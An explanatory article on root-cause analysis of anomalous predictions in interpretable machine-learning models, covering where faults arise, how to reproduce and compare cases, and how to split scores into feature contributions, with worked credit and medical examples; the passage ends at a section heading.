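# Root-Cause Analysis of Anomalous Predictions in Interpretable Models

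## What counts as an anomalous prediction, and what a decomposable model shows

Root-cause analysis traces a failure to its origin so that a repair can keep it from recurring. In machine learning, it starts with an unexpected prediction, such as a low credit score for a borrower with a clean history or a chatbot's partly Thai answer to an English question. The investigator then determines whether the prediction is wrong and, if so, which part of the system caused the error.

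A machine-learning model is a calculation that a computer has fitted to examples, called the training data. Its inputs are features, measured or computed properties such as a person's age or number of late payments. Fitting sets the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the calculation. A parameter that multiplies an input is a weight. A large neural network has billions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and intermediate calculation has a meaning a person can understand, so an investigator can check them one at a time.

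### From a surprise to a root cause

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary's definition of *anomaly* includes departures from a written specification or from "someone's perceptions or experiences", so an anomalous prediction may be correct.

Suppose a navigation app estimates two hours for a drive that normally takes forty minutes. The estimate is surprising, but if a bridge on the route has closed, it is right. If the bridge is open and the driver arrives after forty minutes, the estimate was wrong. The fault might be a record in the map database that still lists the bridge as closed for repairs that have ended. Deleting the record fixes the estimate for this trip. But if the program that imports roadworks notices never removes expired ones, the same error will occur with other bridges. The program's failure to remove expired notices is then the root cause,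 which is the earliest fault whose correction would have prevented this anomaly and others like it.

Specialists in dependable computing make much the same distinctions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error behind the failure. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, as the stale bridge record does until somebody needs that bridge. The phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" reflects the fact that identifying a fault is a judgement, which people sometimes get wrong.

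Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how engineers working on the Claude language models misidentified the root cause of an error. In December 2024, they noticed that their software occasionally dropped the most probable candidate when choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word), and they installed a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation running at different numerical precision, rewrote the code, and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a deeper bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which the workaround had hidden for months.

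### Where the fault can lie

A fault can lie in the raw input, in the code that computes features from it, in the training data or its labels, in the learned parameters, in the goal the developers gave the model, or in the software that serves it.

Raw input can contain mundane errors, such as typos. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 factors, which people enter through a survey. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if 1% of entries contained a typing error, more than half of all surveys would have at least one. If the errors were independent, the share would be about 73%.

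An error in feature code can make a score wrong even when the input and the model are sound. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), described such a case in an order against the credit bureau Equifax. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a scoring server, and some features that depend on dates, such as whether a borrower had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, began to use a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas had not changed. By the time Equifax corrected the code on 8 April, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low.

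A model can learn something false from training data even when every record is accurate. Rudin retells a case in which a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the X-ray machine, not the medical content. The labels, or answers attached to the training examples, can also be wrong.

Learned parameters depend on which features the developers included. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, whose association can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. People at high risk have more reason to get vaccinated, so if their age and illnesses are missing from the features, the fitted model may attribute their extra risk to the vaccine.

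A wrong goal is the hardest fault to find, because the model can pass every test of accuracy on that goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined a widely used system that predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Because less money goes to the care of Black patients, they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

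Serving software sits between the finished model and its users. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, a routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine load-balancing change, it affected 16% in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

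The same fault can appear in more than one of these locations. The "portable" mistake began in the data and ended up in the network's weights, where an investigator who looked only at the weights would find it. Defining the root cause as the earliest correctable fault determines which of the two to name.

Sometimes a prediction looks anomalous only because the expected answer was wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI systems on theoretical physics problems, first marked several answers from OpenAI's Astra model as errors. When the experts who had set those problems rechecked them, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. As models improve, investigators should expect more anomalies like these and should check the expected answer early in their work.

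### Three senses of transparency

Lipton observed that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton allows two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the amount of computation needed for a single prediction, since a decision tree may be far too large to take in as a whole even when each case follows a short path through it. The type of model is a poor guide to transparency, because a linear model with thousands of features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

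In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch in a decision tree might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic is. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adds the condition that people must be able to analyse the components independently of one another.

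Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Fitting a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three properties, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That holds only if simulating a model includes understanding it, because anyone can add up five weighted columns named V1 to V5 without knowing what they stand for.

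Decomposability is the property that matters most for diagnosis, as a small example shows. Rudin reproduces a scoring system, built by a learning algorithm called RiskSLIM, for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. Its five items include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and minus one point for release at 40 or over. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a score of 1 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. These percentages are calculated from log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. Here the log-odds equal the score minus 1, so a score of 1 gives log-odds of zero, which is an even chance, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

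Suppose the model gives a man of 22 with two prior arrests, to whom no other item applies, a risk of 26.9%. The score sheet shows one point for the arrests and minus one for being 40 or over, for a total of 0. The age item is clearly wrong for a man of 22. A clerk had typed his age as 42. With the correct age, his score is 2 and his risk is 73.1%. Repeating the sum would have given 0 again, and a proof that the training algorithm converges would not have helped find the error either.

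A breakdown of a prediction by feature may not reveal the cause of an anomaly, though. In a case like Equifax's, it could show a date-based feature lowering the score, but the cause was in code outside the model. And if a model predicts costs when doctors care about illness, every part may look sensible because every part does help predict costs.

### Explanations inside and outside the calculation

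When a model cannot be decomposed in this way, people use a separate method to explain its predictions after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, vary the inputs and use the changes in the output to estimate how much each input mattered. An inherently interpretable model does not need a separate method because its explanation is part of the calculation.

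*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test for distinguishing intrinsic interpretability from post-hoc explanation. The interpretable parts must lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them changes the output. Changing the points on the score sheet changes the risk, but changing a LIME chart has no effect on the model.

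The difference matters because an explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. An investigator who trusted that rule would look for a feature that the original model does not contain. The rule lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing the parts it names.

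The boundary between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability is not always clear. Some models send most information through named concepts but let the rest flow through a side channel to preserve accuracy. Gao and colleagues count these as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity. When such a model makes an anomalous prediction, the fault may have passed through the side channel. With post-hoc methods, researchers can intervene directly on a network's internal parts and measure the effect, which gives much stronger evidence than a chart of input importance. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, still find many such results too imprecise for debugging, because a single intervention often changes several behaviours at once.

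A part of a model can be on the path to a prediction without meaning what it appears to mean. The vaccination weight in a flu model is on that path, but anyone who reads it as the effect of the vaccine may be badly misled.

### Rudin's case and the reply to it

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models from the start. Her first reason is that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements, including correcting errors in the dataset. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS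 on data from Broward County, Florida.

She also argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. This may be a bigger problem for root-cause analysis, because anomalies are almost by definition unusual cases, and an approximation fitted to typical cases is likely to be least accurate for them. When something goes wrong, the investigator has to troubleshoot both the original model and the explanation.

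Lipton raised the main objection, about predictive power, two years before Rudin wrote. He argued that winning doctors' trust with a transparent model is a short-term goal that might clash with the longer-term goal of improving health care, so anyone who gives up accuracy for transparency should have a good reason. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and analyst time, and that finding the best one can be computationally very hard. But she argues that in high-stakes work, the consequences of a flawed model outweigh the extra effort.

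Rudin seems to have the stronger case for tables of meaningful features, although much of her evidence comes from her own projects. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but that is her experience and doesn't prove that no such problem exists. She overstates her case when she writes that with an interpretable or even an explainable model, the X-ray network's problem "would never have gone unnoticed", because the researchers who built the network did notice it. The reply to her is strongest for language. Gao and colleagues write that models transparent by construction historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. They see newer designs closing the gap, but some of the results they review come from fairly small models.

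### The model families

Linear models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Additive models replace each weight with a shape function, a learned curve that turns one feature's value into its contribution to the score. Explainable boosting machines are widely used additive models that can also include a few terms for pairs of features.

Decision trees and rule lists sort cases by a series of conditions. The first rule in the three-rule alternative to COMPAS predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, and the model predicts no arrest for anyone its rules don't cover.

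A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named in advance, such as the signs a radiologist would look for in a knee X-ray, and then computes the prediction from those concepts.

Developers can make a neural network decomposable by training it so that most of its weights are zero, which leaves few enough connections for a person to trace. They can also split a trained network's weight matrices into simple pieces, called weight components, that sum to the original matrices. Like post-hoc explanation, this happens after training, but the components together are the weights that compute the output, so an investigator can remove one and see what changes.

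## Reproducing the anomaly and choosing what to compare it with

Before examining how any of these models works internally, an investigator tries to reproduce the anomaly by running the same input again. If the same strange output appears, the investigator can rerun the calculation as often as needed to study it. If it doesn't, something besides the input and the model affected the output, and the investigator next needs to find out what it was.

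### Saving the case and running it again

Rerunning a prediction requires the raw input, the features the system computed from it, the exact version of the model, and the settings. The settings include the threshold that turns a score into a decision and, for a language model, any instructions the product adds to the user's message. The system has to record all of this when it makes the prediction, because databases change, and a borrower's file today may differ from the one a scoring model used in March.

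*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes such a log for a system that screens simulated bank payments for money laundering. For each decision, the log records the model version, a fingerprint of the feature definitions, the code version, and the explanation the system gave at the time. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025) describes keeping the datasets, settings and saved models from every training run so that the run could be repeated exactly.

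The investigator first runs the saved model on the saved features. If this reproduces the strange output, any fault is probably in the features or the model. If the output is normal, the live system did something different with the same features, and the serving software is the most likely cause.

Tiny numerical differences between runs are common and usually harmless, but they can change decisions when scores are near a threshold. When Abolfadl converted a model to another file format, the converted model calculated at lower precision, and the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth. The system raised an alert at any score above about 0.0004. The conversion changed 774 of 303,129 decisions, all of them to alerts, which increased the number of alerts by 12%. An investigator should therefore compare decisions as well as scores.

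### Recomputing the features

The next step is to recompute the features from the raw input, preferably with the code that prepared the training data, and compare them with the saved ones. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines training–serving skew as a difference between the feature values a model receives in training and in production. A common cause is writing the feature code twice, once to process historical data in bulk and once for live requests.

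Abolfadl tried to prevent this by defining each of 29 features once and generating the different versions of the code from that definition. Automated tests then checked that the versions agreed. Other tests replaced all future payments with different ones and checked that no earlier feature value changed. The tests found three bugs that human reviewers had missed:

- An account making its first payment appeared to have one earlier payment.
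- A feature meant to describe an account's outgoing payments sometimes used its incoming ones.
- Payments made in the same millisecond as the current one counted as earlier payments.

An accuracy test on stored data can miss a bug in the code that computes features for live requests. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, reports a test of a candidate model with such a bug deliberately planted in it. The candidate got a perfect score for ranking cases in the stored test data. The test was designed so that the candidate would pass, so the score is not evidence of quality, but it shows that a model can pass while its live code is broken. In a shadow comparison, where a candidate handles requests alongside the current model without affecting anyone, the two models' scores then differed by 0.61 on average, well over the limit of 0.05.

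Even identical code can produce different feature values if the live data is late. A feature such as "payments in the last hour" may be several minutes behind when the model uses it, and an investigator who recomputes it the next day will get the complete count. The log therefore needs to include the computed features as well as the raw input.

### When the cause is outside the model

Anthropic's 2025 investigation of Claude shows how hard it can be to reproduce an anomaly. The three bugs, which misrouted requests, inserted stray Thai and Chinese characters, and dropped tokens, overlapped in August and affected different models at different rates. Anthropic found that about 30% of users of its programming tool, Claude Code, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed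 nothing.

The bug that dropped likely tokens was even harder to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, one of the models it suspected was affected, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

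The company's tests had also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often lacked the input they needed to rerun the model.

These causes were all in the serving software, so even a perfect decomposition of Claude's weights into meaningful components would not have found them. A small test program containing only the suspect operation isolated the token bug. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the compiler for Google's TPU chips.

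Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in 2026. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and less capable, and engineers traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. An unrelated display change hid the bug in most staff sessions, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. Another was a new line in the model's hidden instructions telling it to keep answers short. Engineers found its effect by removing lines one at a time and rerunning a broad set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Without a saved copy of those instructions, an investigator might easily have blamed the model.

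### An isolated case or one of a group

Once the anomaly is reproducible, it helps to check whether the model makes the same mistake elsewhere, because a single bad prediction may come from a typing error, while a hundred similar ones suggest a fault in something the cases share. KubeDojo's *ML Interpretability + Failure Slicing*, a training course, warns of a team that spends a week reading individual explanations of 50,000 denials when a table of error rates by group would have shown the problem in ten minutes.

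Such a table works only if someone thinks of the right groups, but the groups can also be learned from the model's mistakes. *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, 2025) presents a fast way to do this. Its tool, MMDFAST, takes cases with known answers and marks each prediction as right or wrong. It then trains a second model to predict those marks and keeps the three features most useful to that model.

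Next, the tool fits a small decision tree to the marks, which yields rules with at most two conditions each. A rule's precision, P, is the share of the cases it covers that the original model got wrong. Its recall, R, is the share of all the model's errors that it covers. The tool picks the rule with the highest value of 1.25PR/(0.25P + R), which favours precision over recall. It then sets aside the cases the rule covers and repeats the process on the rest until the rules together cover 60% of the errors.

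One of the datasets contains about 50,000 records from Python software projects, and the model predicts whether two sets of changes will conflict. In MMDFAST's results, errors were most common when developers had changed files in parallel and made more than one commit (a saved set of changes), or when the changes added more than 23 lines.

Eberlein and colleagues compared MMDFAST with an earlier method, MMD, on 11 datasets. MMDFAST had a better balance of precision and recall on 10, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the other, a set of 300 heart-failure patients. On the Python data, MMDFAST raised precision from 17% to 34% and recall from 48% to 62%, and cut the running time from about 32 minutes to under two seconds.

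Even so, on every dataset except the heart-failure one, most of the predictions that matched the rules were correct. A rule with a precision of 34% can still be useful. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, predictions matching such a rule are about seven times as likely to be wrong as the average prediction. Other rules narrow the search much less. The hotel-bookings rule covered every booking made between 8 and 228 days ahead, with a precision of 20%. The experiments also used only random forests, which combine many decision trees.

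A rule describes where errors cluster, but someone still has to find out why. Engineers at Facebook used MMD on the Bug2Commit model and found that long iPhone crash reports were a major source of its errors. They added features to handle those reports, and the errors decreased.

The method also depends on correct labels. In Abolfadl's simulated payments, only 14.5% of the criminal ones had a confirmed label, and the rest were labeled legitimate. If a model caught one of the unconfirmed crimes, MMDFAST would count that as a mistake, and the resulting rules might describe cases that the model got right. Rules that cover 60% of the errors can also leave out a rare kind of failure, so an anomaly that matches no rule may still be one of a small group of similar errors.

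### Choosing a reference case

Explaining why a score is low means explaining why it is lower than some other score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method that divides a prediction into contributions needs a reference, whether or not its users state one. Common references are an input of all zeros, the population average, and a sample of real cases.

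Suppose a credit model starts at 600, adds 2 points for each year of credit history and subtracts 40 for each late payment. An applicant with three years of history and two late payments scores 526. The average applicant has 15 years of history and one late payment, and scores 590. The shorter history accounts for 24 points of the 64-point gap, and the extra late payment accounts for the other 40.

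Someone who also has three years of history but no late payments scores 606, which is 80 points more than the applicant. The late payments account for the whole gap. If the previous release of the model subtracted only 10 points per late payment, it would have given the same applicant 586, and the new release would account for the whole 60-point drop. All three explanations are correct, but only the last would lead an investigator to check why the penalty quadrupled.

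The population average is easy to compute and suits a general question, such as what sets this applicant apart. But it may not match any real person, and it gives large contributions to features that are merely unusual. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explained the same network's predictions using the same method with two different references, and got very different pictures. The paper says that "neither picture is wrong", and that a variable may appear important simply because its value is far from the reference. Tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, and switching between zero, the mean and the median can change which features seem to matter.

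Comparing the anomaly with a similar normal case removes the ordinary differences and leaves fewer possible causes. But if the investigator matches on a broken feature, the search may return a case with the same broken value, and the fault will not show up in the comparison. It seems safer to match on the raw input and to use several cases. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, recommend averaging over many reference points when any single one would be noisy or arbitrary.

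If the anomaly appeared after an update, the best reference is the previous release's prediction for the same case. Running the old model on the new input is often enough to show whether the update matters. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) also subtracts each feature's old contribution from its new one, using the same baseline for both models. In five of the 45 pairs of models tested, the change was cosmetic and the ten most important features stayed the same. However, the previous release only shows what the system used to do, which may also have been wrong.

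### Splitting a change between releases

Often the input and the model have both changed since the last normal prediction. The investigator then wants to know how much of the change in the score came from each.

Take one term of a linear model, a weight w times a feature value x. The old values are w₀ and x₀, and the new ones are w₁ and x₁. If the input changes first, the old weight applies to that change and the new feature value applies to the change in weight:

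w₁x₁ − w₀x₀ = w₀(x₁ − x₀) + x₁(w₁ − w₀)

If the model changes first, the new weight and the old feature value apply instead:

w₁x₁ − w₀x₀ = w₁(x₁ − x₀) + x₀(w₁ − w₀)

Both equations are exact. Averaging them gives

w₁x₁ − w₀x₀ = ½(w₀ + w₁)(x₁ − x₀) + ½(x₀ + x₁)(w₁ − w₀)

so the input part is the mean weight times the change in x, and the model part is the mean x times the change in weight. Suppose w rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and x from 2 to 4. The term grows from 1.0 to 3.2, a change of 2.2.

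| Order of change | Input part | Model part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input first | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Model first | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Average | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

For a linear model, the investigator sums each part across all features and adds any change in the constant term to the model part. For a classifier, the sums should be in log-odds, because contributions do not add up on the probability scale.

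Economists use the same arithmetic to study differences in average pay between groups. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, credits the midpoint version to Reimers in 1983. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, applied it to individual cases. They fitted linear models to the earnings of 595 Americans in 1976 and 1982, and attributed 76% of the average growth to changes in the model and 24% to changes in the inputs. This average explanation would have been wrong for the person whose earnings grew most, because the main cause in that case was a change in the inputs, with six more years of experience and ten more weeks of work a year.

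If a driver has not changed, its part of the shift is zero. At Equifax, the feature code changed but the scoring formulas did not, so this method would have attributed the entire shift to the inputs and directed investigators away from the formulas.

For an additive model, call a feature's old shape function f₀ and its new one f₁. Averaging over the two orders gives

input part = ½[f₀(x₁) − f₀(x₀)] + ½[f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₀)]

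model part = ½[f₁(x₀) − f₀(x₀)] + ½[f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₁)]

These add up to f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₀), the full change in the term. The same formulas work for any model if f stands for the whole model and x for the whole input, and they need only four runs. Both curves should be on the same baseline, because some additive models shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. New training data can then move a curve without changing any prediction, because the constant term offsets the shift.

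Suppose a patient's blood pressure rises between two model releases, and the new curve has a spike at the higher reading. The old curve gives 0.2 at the lower reading and 0.3 at the higher one, while the new curve gives 0.2 and 1.1, so the total change is 0.9. If the input changes first, the model change accounts for 0.8 of this. If the model changes first, it accounts for none, because the two curves agree at the lower reading. Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.5 to the input and 0.4 to the model, which makes the blood pressure look like the main cause even though the spike is the obvious thing to investigate.

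The arbitrary step is dividing the joint effect, which exists only because both the input and the model changed. In the linear example, changing the input alone adds 1.0 and changing the model alone adds 0.6. The joint effect, the change in w times the change in x, adds another 0.6. Averaging assigns half of it to each cause. This treats the causes symmetrically, but nothing in the model or the data requires it. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes a three-part split that lists the joint effect separately. Budhathoki and colleagues say that if the changes have a natural order, an analyst may prefer to follow that order instead of averaging.

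Averaging can also hide the fact that the two orders give opposite signs. If w goes from −0.5 to 0.8 while x rises from 2 to 4, the input part is −1.0 in one order and +1.6 in the other, and the average is +0.3. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals by splitting the gap between men's and women's death rates in intensive care in 139 subsets of the data. With linear models, the choice of reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, but only two of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With a pretrained neural network, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. They advise analysts to report the results with each group as the reference.

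In an extreme case, both averaged parts can be zero even though the weight and the input have both changed. Budhathoki and colleagues give the example of a weight and an input that both go from +1 to −1, which leaves the output at 1.

For a single anomaly, it is easy to report all four values, which can be used to calculate the effect of each repair. Returning to the old release would lower the patient's score by f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₁), or 0.8. If the new blood pressure reading turned out to be a mistake, replacing it with the old one would lower the score by f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₀), or 0.9. The two effects add up to more than the total change because either repair would remove the joint effect.

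## Splitting one prediction into contributions

Once an investigator can rerun the strange prediction and has something to compare it with, the next step is to split its score into contributions, the amounts that individual features add. A simple interpretable model computes its score by adding these amounts, so the split is exact. But there is often more than one exact way to split the same score, and the choice affects which feature looks responsible.

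### Linear and additive models

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. In the earlier credit model, two late payments contribute −80. The starting value, 600 in that model, is the intercept.

A generalized additive model, the formal name for a model made of shape functions, has the form

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where β₀ is the intercept and each f is the shape function for one feature. In a classifier, the score is usually in log-odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

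An explainable boosting machine stores each shape function as a lookup table. *EBM Internals*, part of the documentation for the open-source library InterpretML, works through a small example with two features, a country and a number. For the values Fiji and 8.0, the tables give +84.55 and +15.45, which add to the intercept of 450 for a prediction of 550. The library's graphs plot the same table entries, so a contribution read off a graph is exactly what the model added.

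The tables have an entry for every possible number. In the example, the lowest bin (range of values) includes everything under 7.5, so a value of minus one million would get the same contribution as 7.0, without any warning. Missing values and categories that never occurred in training have their own bins, which contribute 0 in this example. Developers can make the model raise an error for unseen categories instead.

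In models with terms for pairs of features, each pair term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a two-dimensional table. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes how the library automatically detects useful pairs and adds their contributions to those of the single features. The sum is still exact, but a pair's contribution belongs to the two features jointly.

### A credit example

Suppose a lender uses an additive model without pair terms to estimate the risk that an applicant will default on a loan. For an applicant with a steady job and no missed payments, the model gives a risk of 71%, but the loan officers expected less than 10%.

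| Part of the score | As first scored | With income corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Debt ratio | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Missed payments | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Account age | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Income | +3.4 | −0.3 |
| Total (log-odds) | 0.9 | −2.8 |
| Default risk | 71% | 5.7% |

The intercept alone would give a risk of 10%. The investigator ranks the contributions by size and finds that income has the largest, more than eight times the next. The saved input has an income of 48, but the application form has 48,000, so someone had entered the income in thousands. An income of 48 falls in the lowest bin of the income curve, where the contribution is +3.4, compared with −0.3 at 48,000. Since the model has no pair terms, correcting the income changes only the income row, and the investigator can work out the new risk by hand.

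The debt ratio shows why contributions should stay in log-odds. It adds 0.3 to the log-odds in both columns, but removing it would lower the risk from 71% to 65% in the first and from 5.7% to 4.3% in the second.

The ranking led the investigator to income but could not show what was wrong with it. The same +3.4 could have appeared if the clerk had typed 48,000 correctly and the feature code had divided it by 1,000. It could also have come from a false spike in the income curve at 48,000, or from an applicant who really had almost no income, in which case the high risk might be right. To tell these apart, the investigator has to compare the form with the saved value, rerun the feature code and inspect the income curve.

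A ranking can also miss a fault that makes a contribution too small. If the applicant had missed six payments and the lender's records showed none, missed payments would still contribute −0.4 and rank well below income. Comparing the applicant with a typical one wouldn't help, because most applicants have no missed payments and also get −0.4. Finding the error would require checking the original payment records.

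### Decision trees and rule lists

An investigator can calculate each feature's contribution to a decision tree's prediction from the path a case takes, even though the tree doesn't predict by adding contributions. Each point on the path has a mean, the average outcome of the training cases that reached it. The investigator starts from the mean for all the training cases and assigns the change in the mean at each split to the feature used there. The contributions add up to the prediction minus the overall mean.

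*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how this method can go wrong. In the paper's first tree, a patient with both fever and cough has a risk score of 80, and everyone else has a score of 0. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the overall mean is 20. The tree splits on fever first, and the mean for patients with fever is 40. For a patient with both symptoms, fever therefore contributes +20 and cough +40.

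The second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. The overall mean is 25, the mean for patients with a cough is 50, and a patient with both symptoms scores 90, so cough contributes +25 and fever +40. Cough matters more in the second tree than in the first, yet its contribution falls from 40 to 25. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains that the method considers only the order in which the tree uses the features.

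The path is still an exact record of the conditions the case met, and the investigator can check each one against the input. But the sizes of the contributions don't reliably show which feature matters most. They are also risky to compare between releases, because retraining can change the order of the splits even when the predictions stay the same.

In a rule list, the first rule whose conditions hold decides the prediction. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) state formally that a rule applies to a case only if its conditions are true and no earlier rule matched. An explanation therefore has to include the earlier rules that did not match as well as the one that did.

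Their algorithm produced the three-rule alternative to COMPAS. The list predicts a new offence for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and then for anyone with more than three priors. A man of 30 with two recorded priors matches none of these rules, so the prediction is "no". If he actually has four, the third rule should have applied, and the investigator will find the error only by checking the conditions of the rules he didn't match.

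Some conditions in the rule that did apply may be irrelevant. In one example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, a rule has four conditions, but two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. A prediction can also have two separate sufficient reasons. Take a list with the same structure as another of their examples:

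- Decline anyone with missed payments and a high debt ratio.
- Otherwise, approve anyone with a verified income.
- Decline everyone else.

An applicant with missed payments, high debt and an unverified income gets a refusal from the first rule. If the missed payments were recorded by mistake, correcting them means the first rule no longer applies, but the applicant still gets a refusal because the income is unverified. An investigator who sees no change in the outcome might wrongly conclude that the error did not contribute to the original refusal.

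Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one minimal set of sufficient conditions for a rule list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every list. In their experiments on lists of practical size, however, a logic solver could usually find every minimal set.

### The zero point and correlated features

A feature's contribution depends on the baseline it is measured from. Suppose the account-age curve in the credit example is a straight line that lowers the log-odds by 0.05 for each year. Measured from a brand-new account, a four-year-old account contributes −0.2. If the lender instead measures from the average account age of ten years, the same account contributes +0.3, and the intercept moves from −2.2 to −2.7 to compensate. The prediction is the same, but account age now seems to raise the risk instead of lowering it. Both descriptions are correct, because the account is older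 than a new one and younger than average. When each curve is shifted to average zero over the training data, a positive contribution means that the feature adds more to the log-odds than it does on average.

Correlated features cause a different problem, because the training data may not determine how to divide the contribution among them. For example, a linear model might use two records of each applicant's income, one from the bank and one from the employer, both in thousands. If the two records always agree in the training data, all three pairs of weights below make identical predictions on that data.

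| Weights (bank, employer) | Both records show 50 | Bank shows 0, employer shows 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 and 0 | −2.0 + 0 = −2.0 | 0 |
| −0.02 and −0.02 | −1.0 − 1.0 = −2.0 | −1.0 |
| +0.06 and −0.10 | +3.0 − 5.0 = −2.0 | −5.0 |

When the bank record is wrongly zero, the first two pairs of weights raise the score and the third lowers it. For an ordinary applicant, we can learn very little about either record's role from the separate contributions, but they matter a lot when the records don't match.

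Explainable boosting machines reduce this problem by training on one feature at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that no feature is assigned the whole effect just because it came first. The effect tends to be spread across the correlated features, so each can rank low even when their combined contribution is large. If ten versions of income equally shared the +3.4 in the credit example, each would contribute +0.34, about as much as the debt ratio.

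One remedy is to treat related features as a group. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes grouping features by how strongly they depend on one another. In an additive model, an investigator can add up the contributions within each group. It seems wise to keep the individual contributions too, since a sum of −2.0 looks harmless even when it consists of +3.0 and −5.0.

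### Interactions that can move between terms

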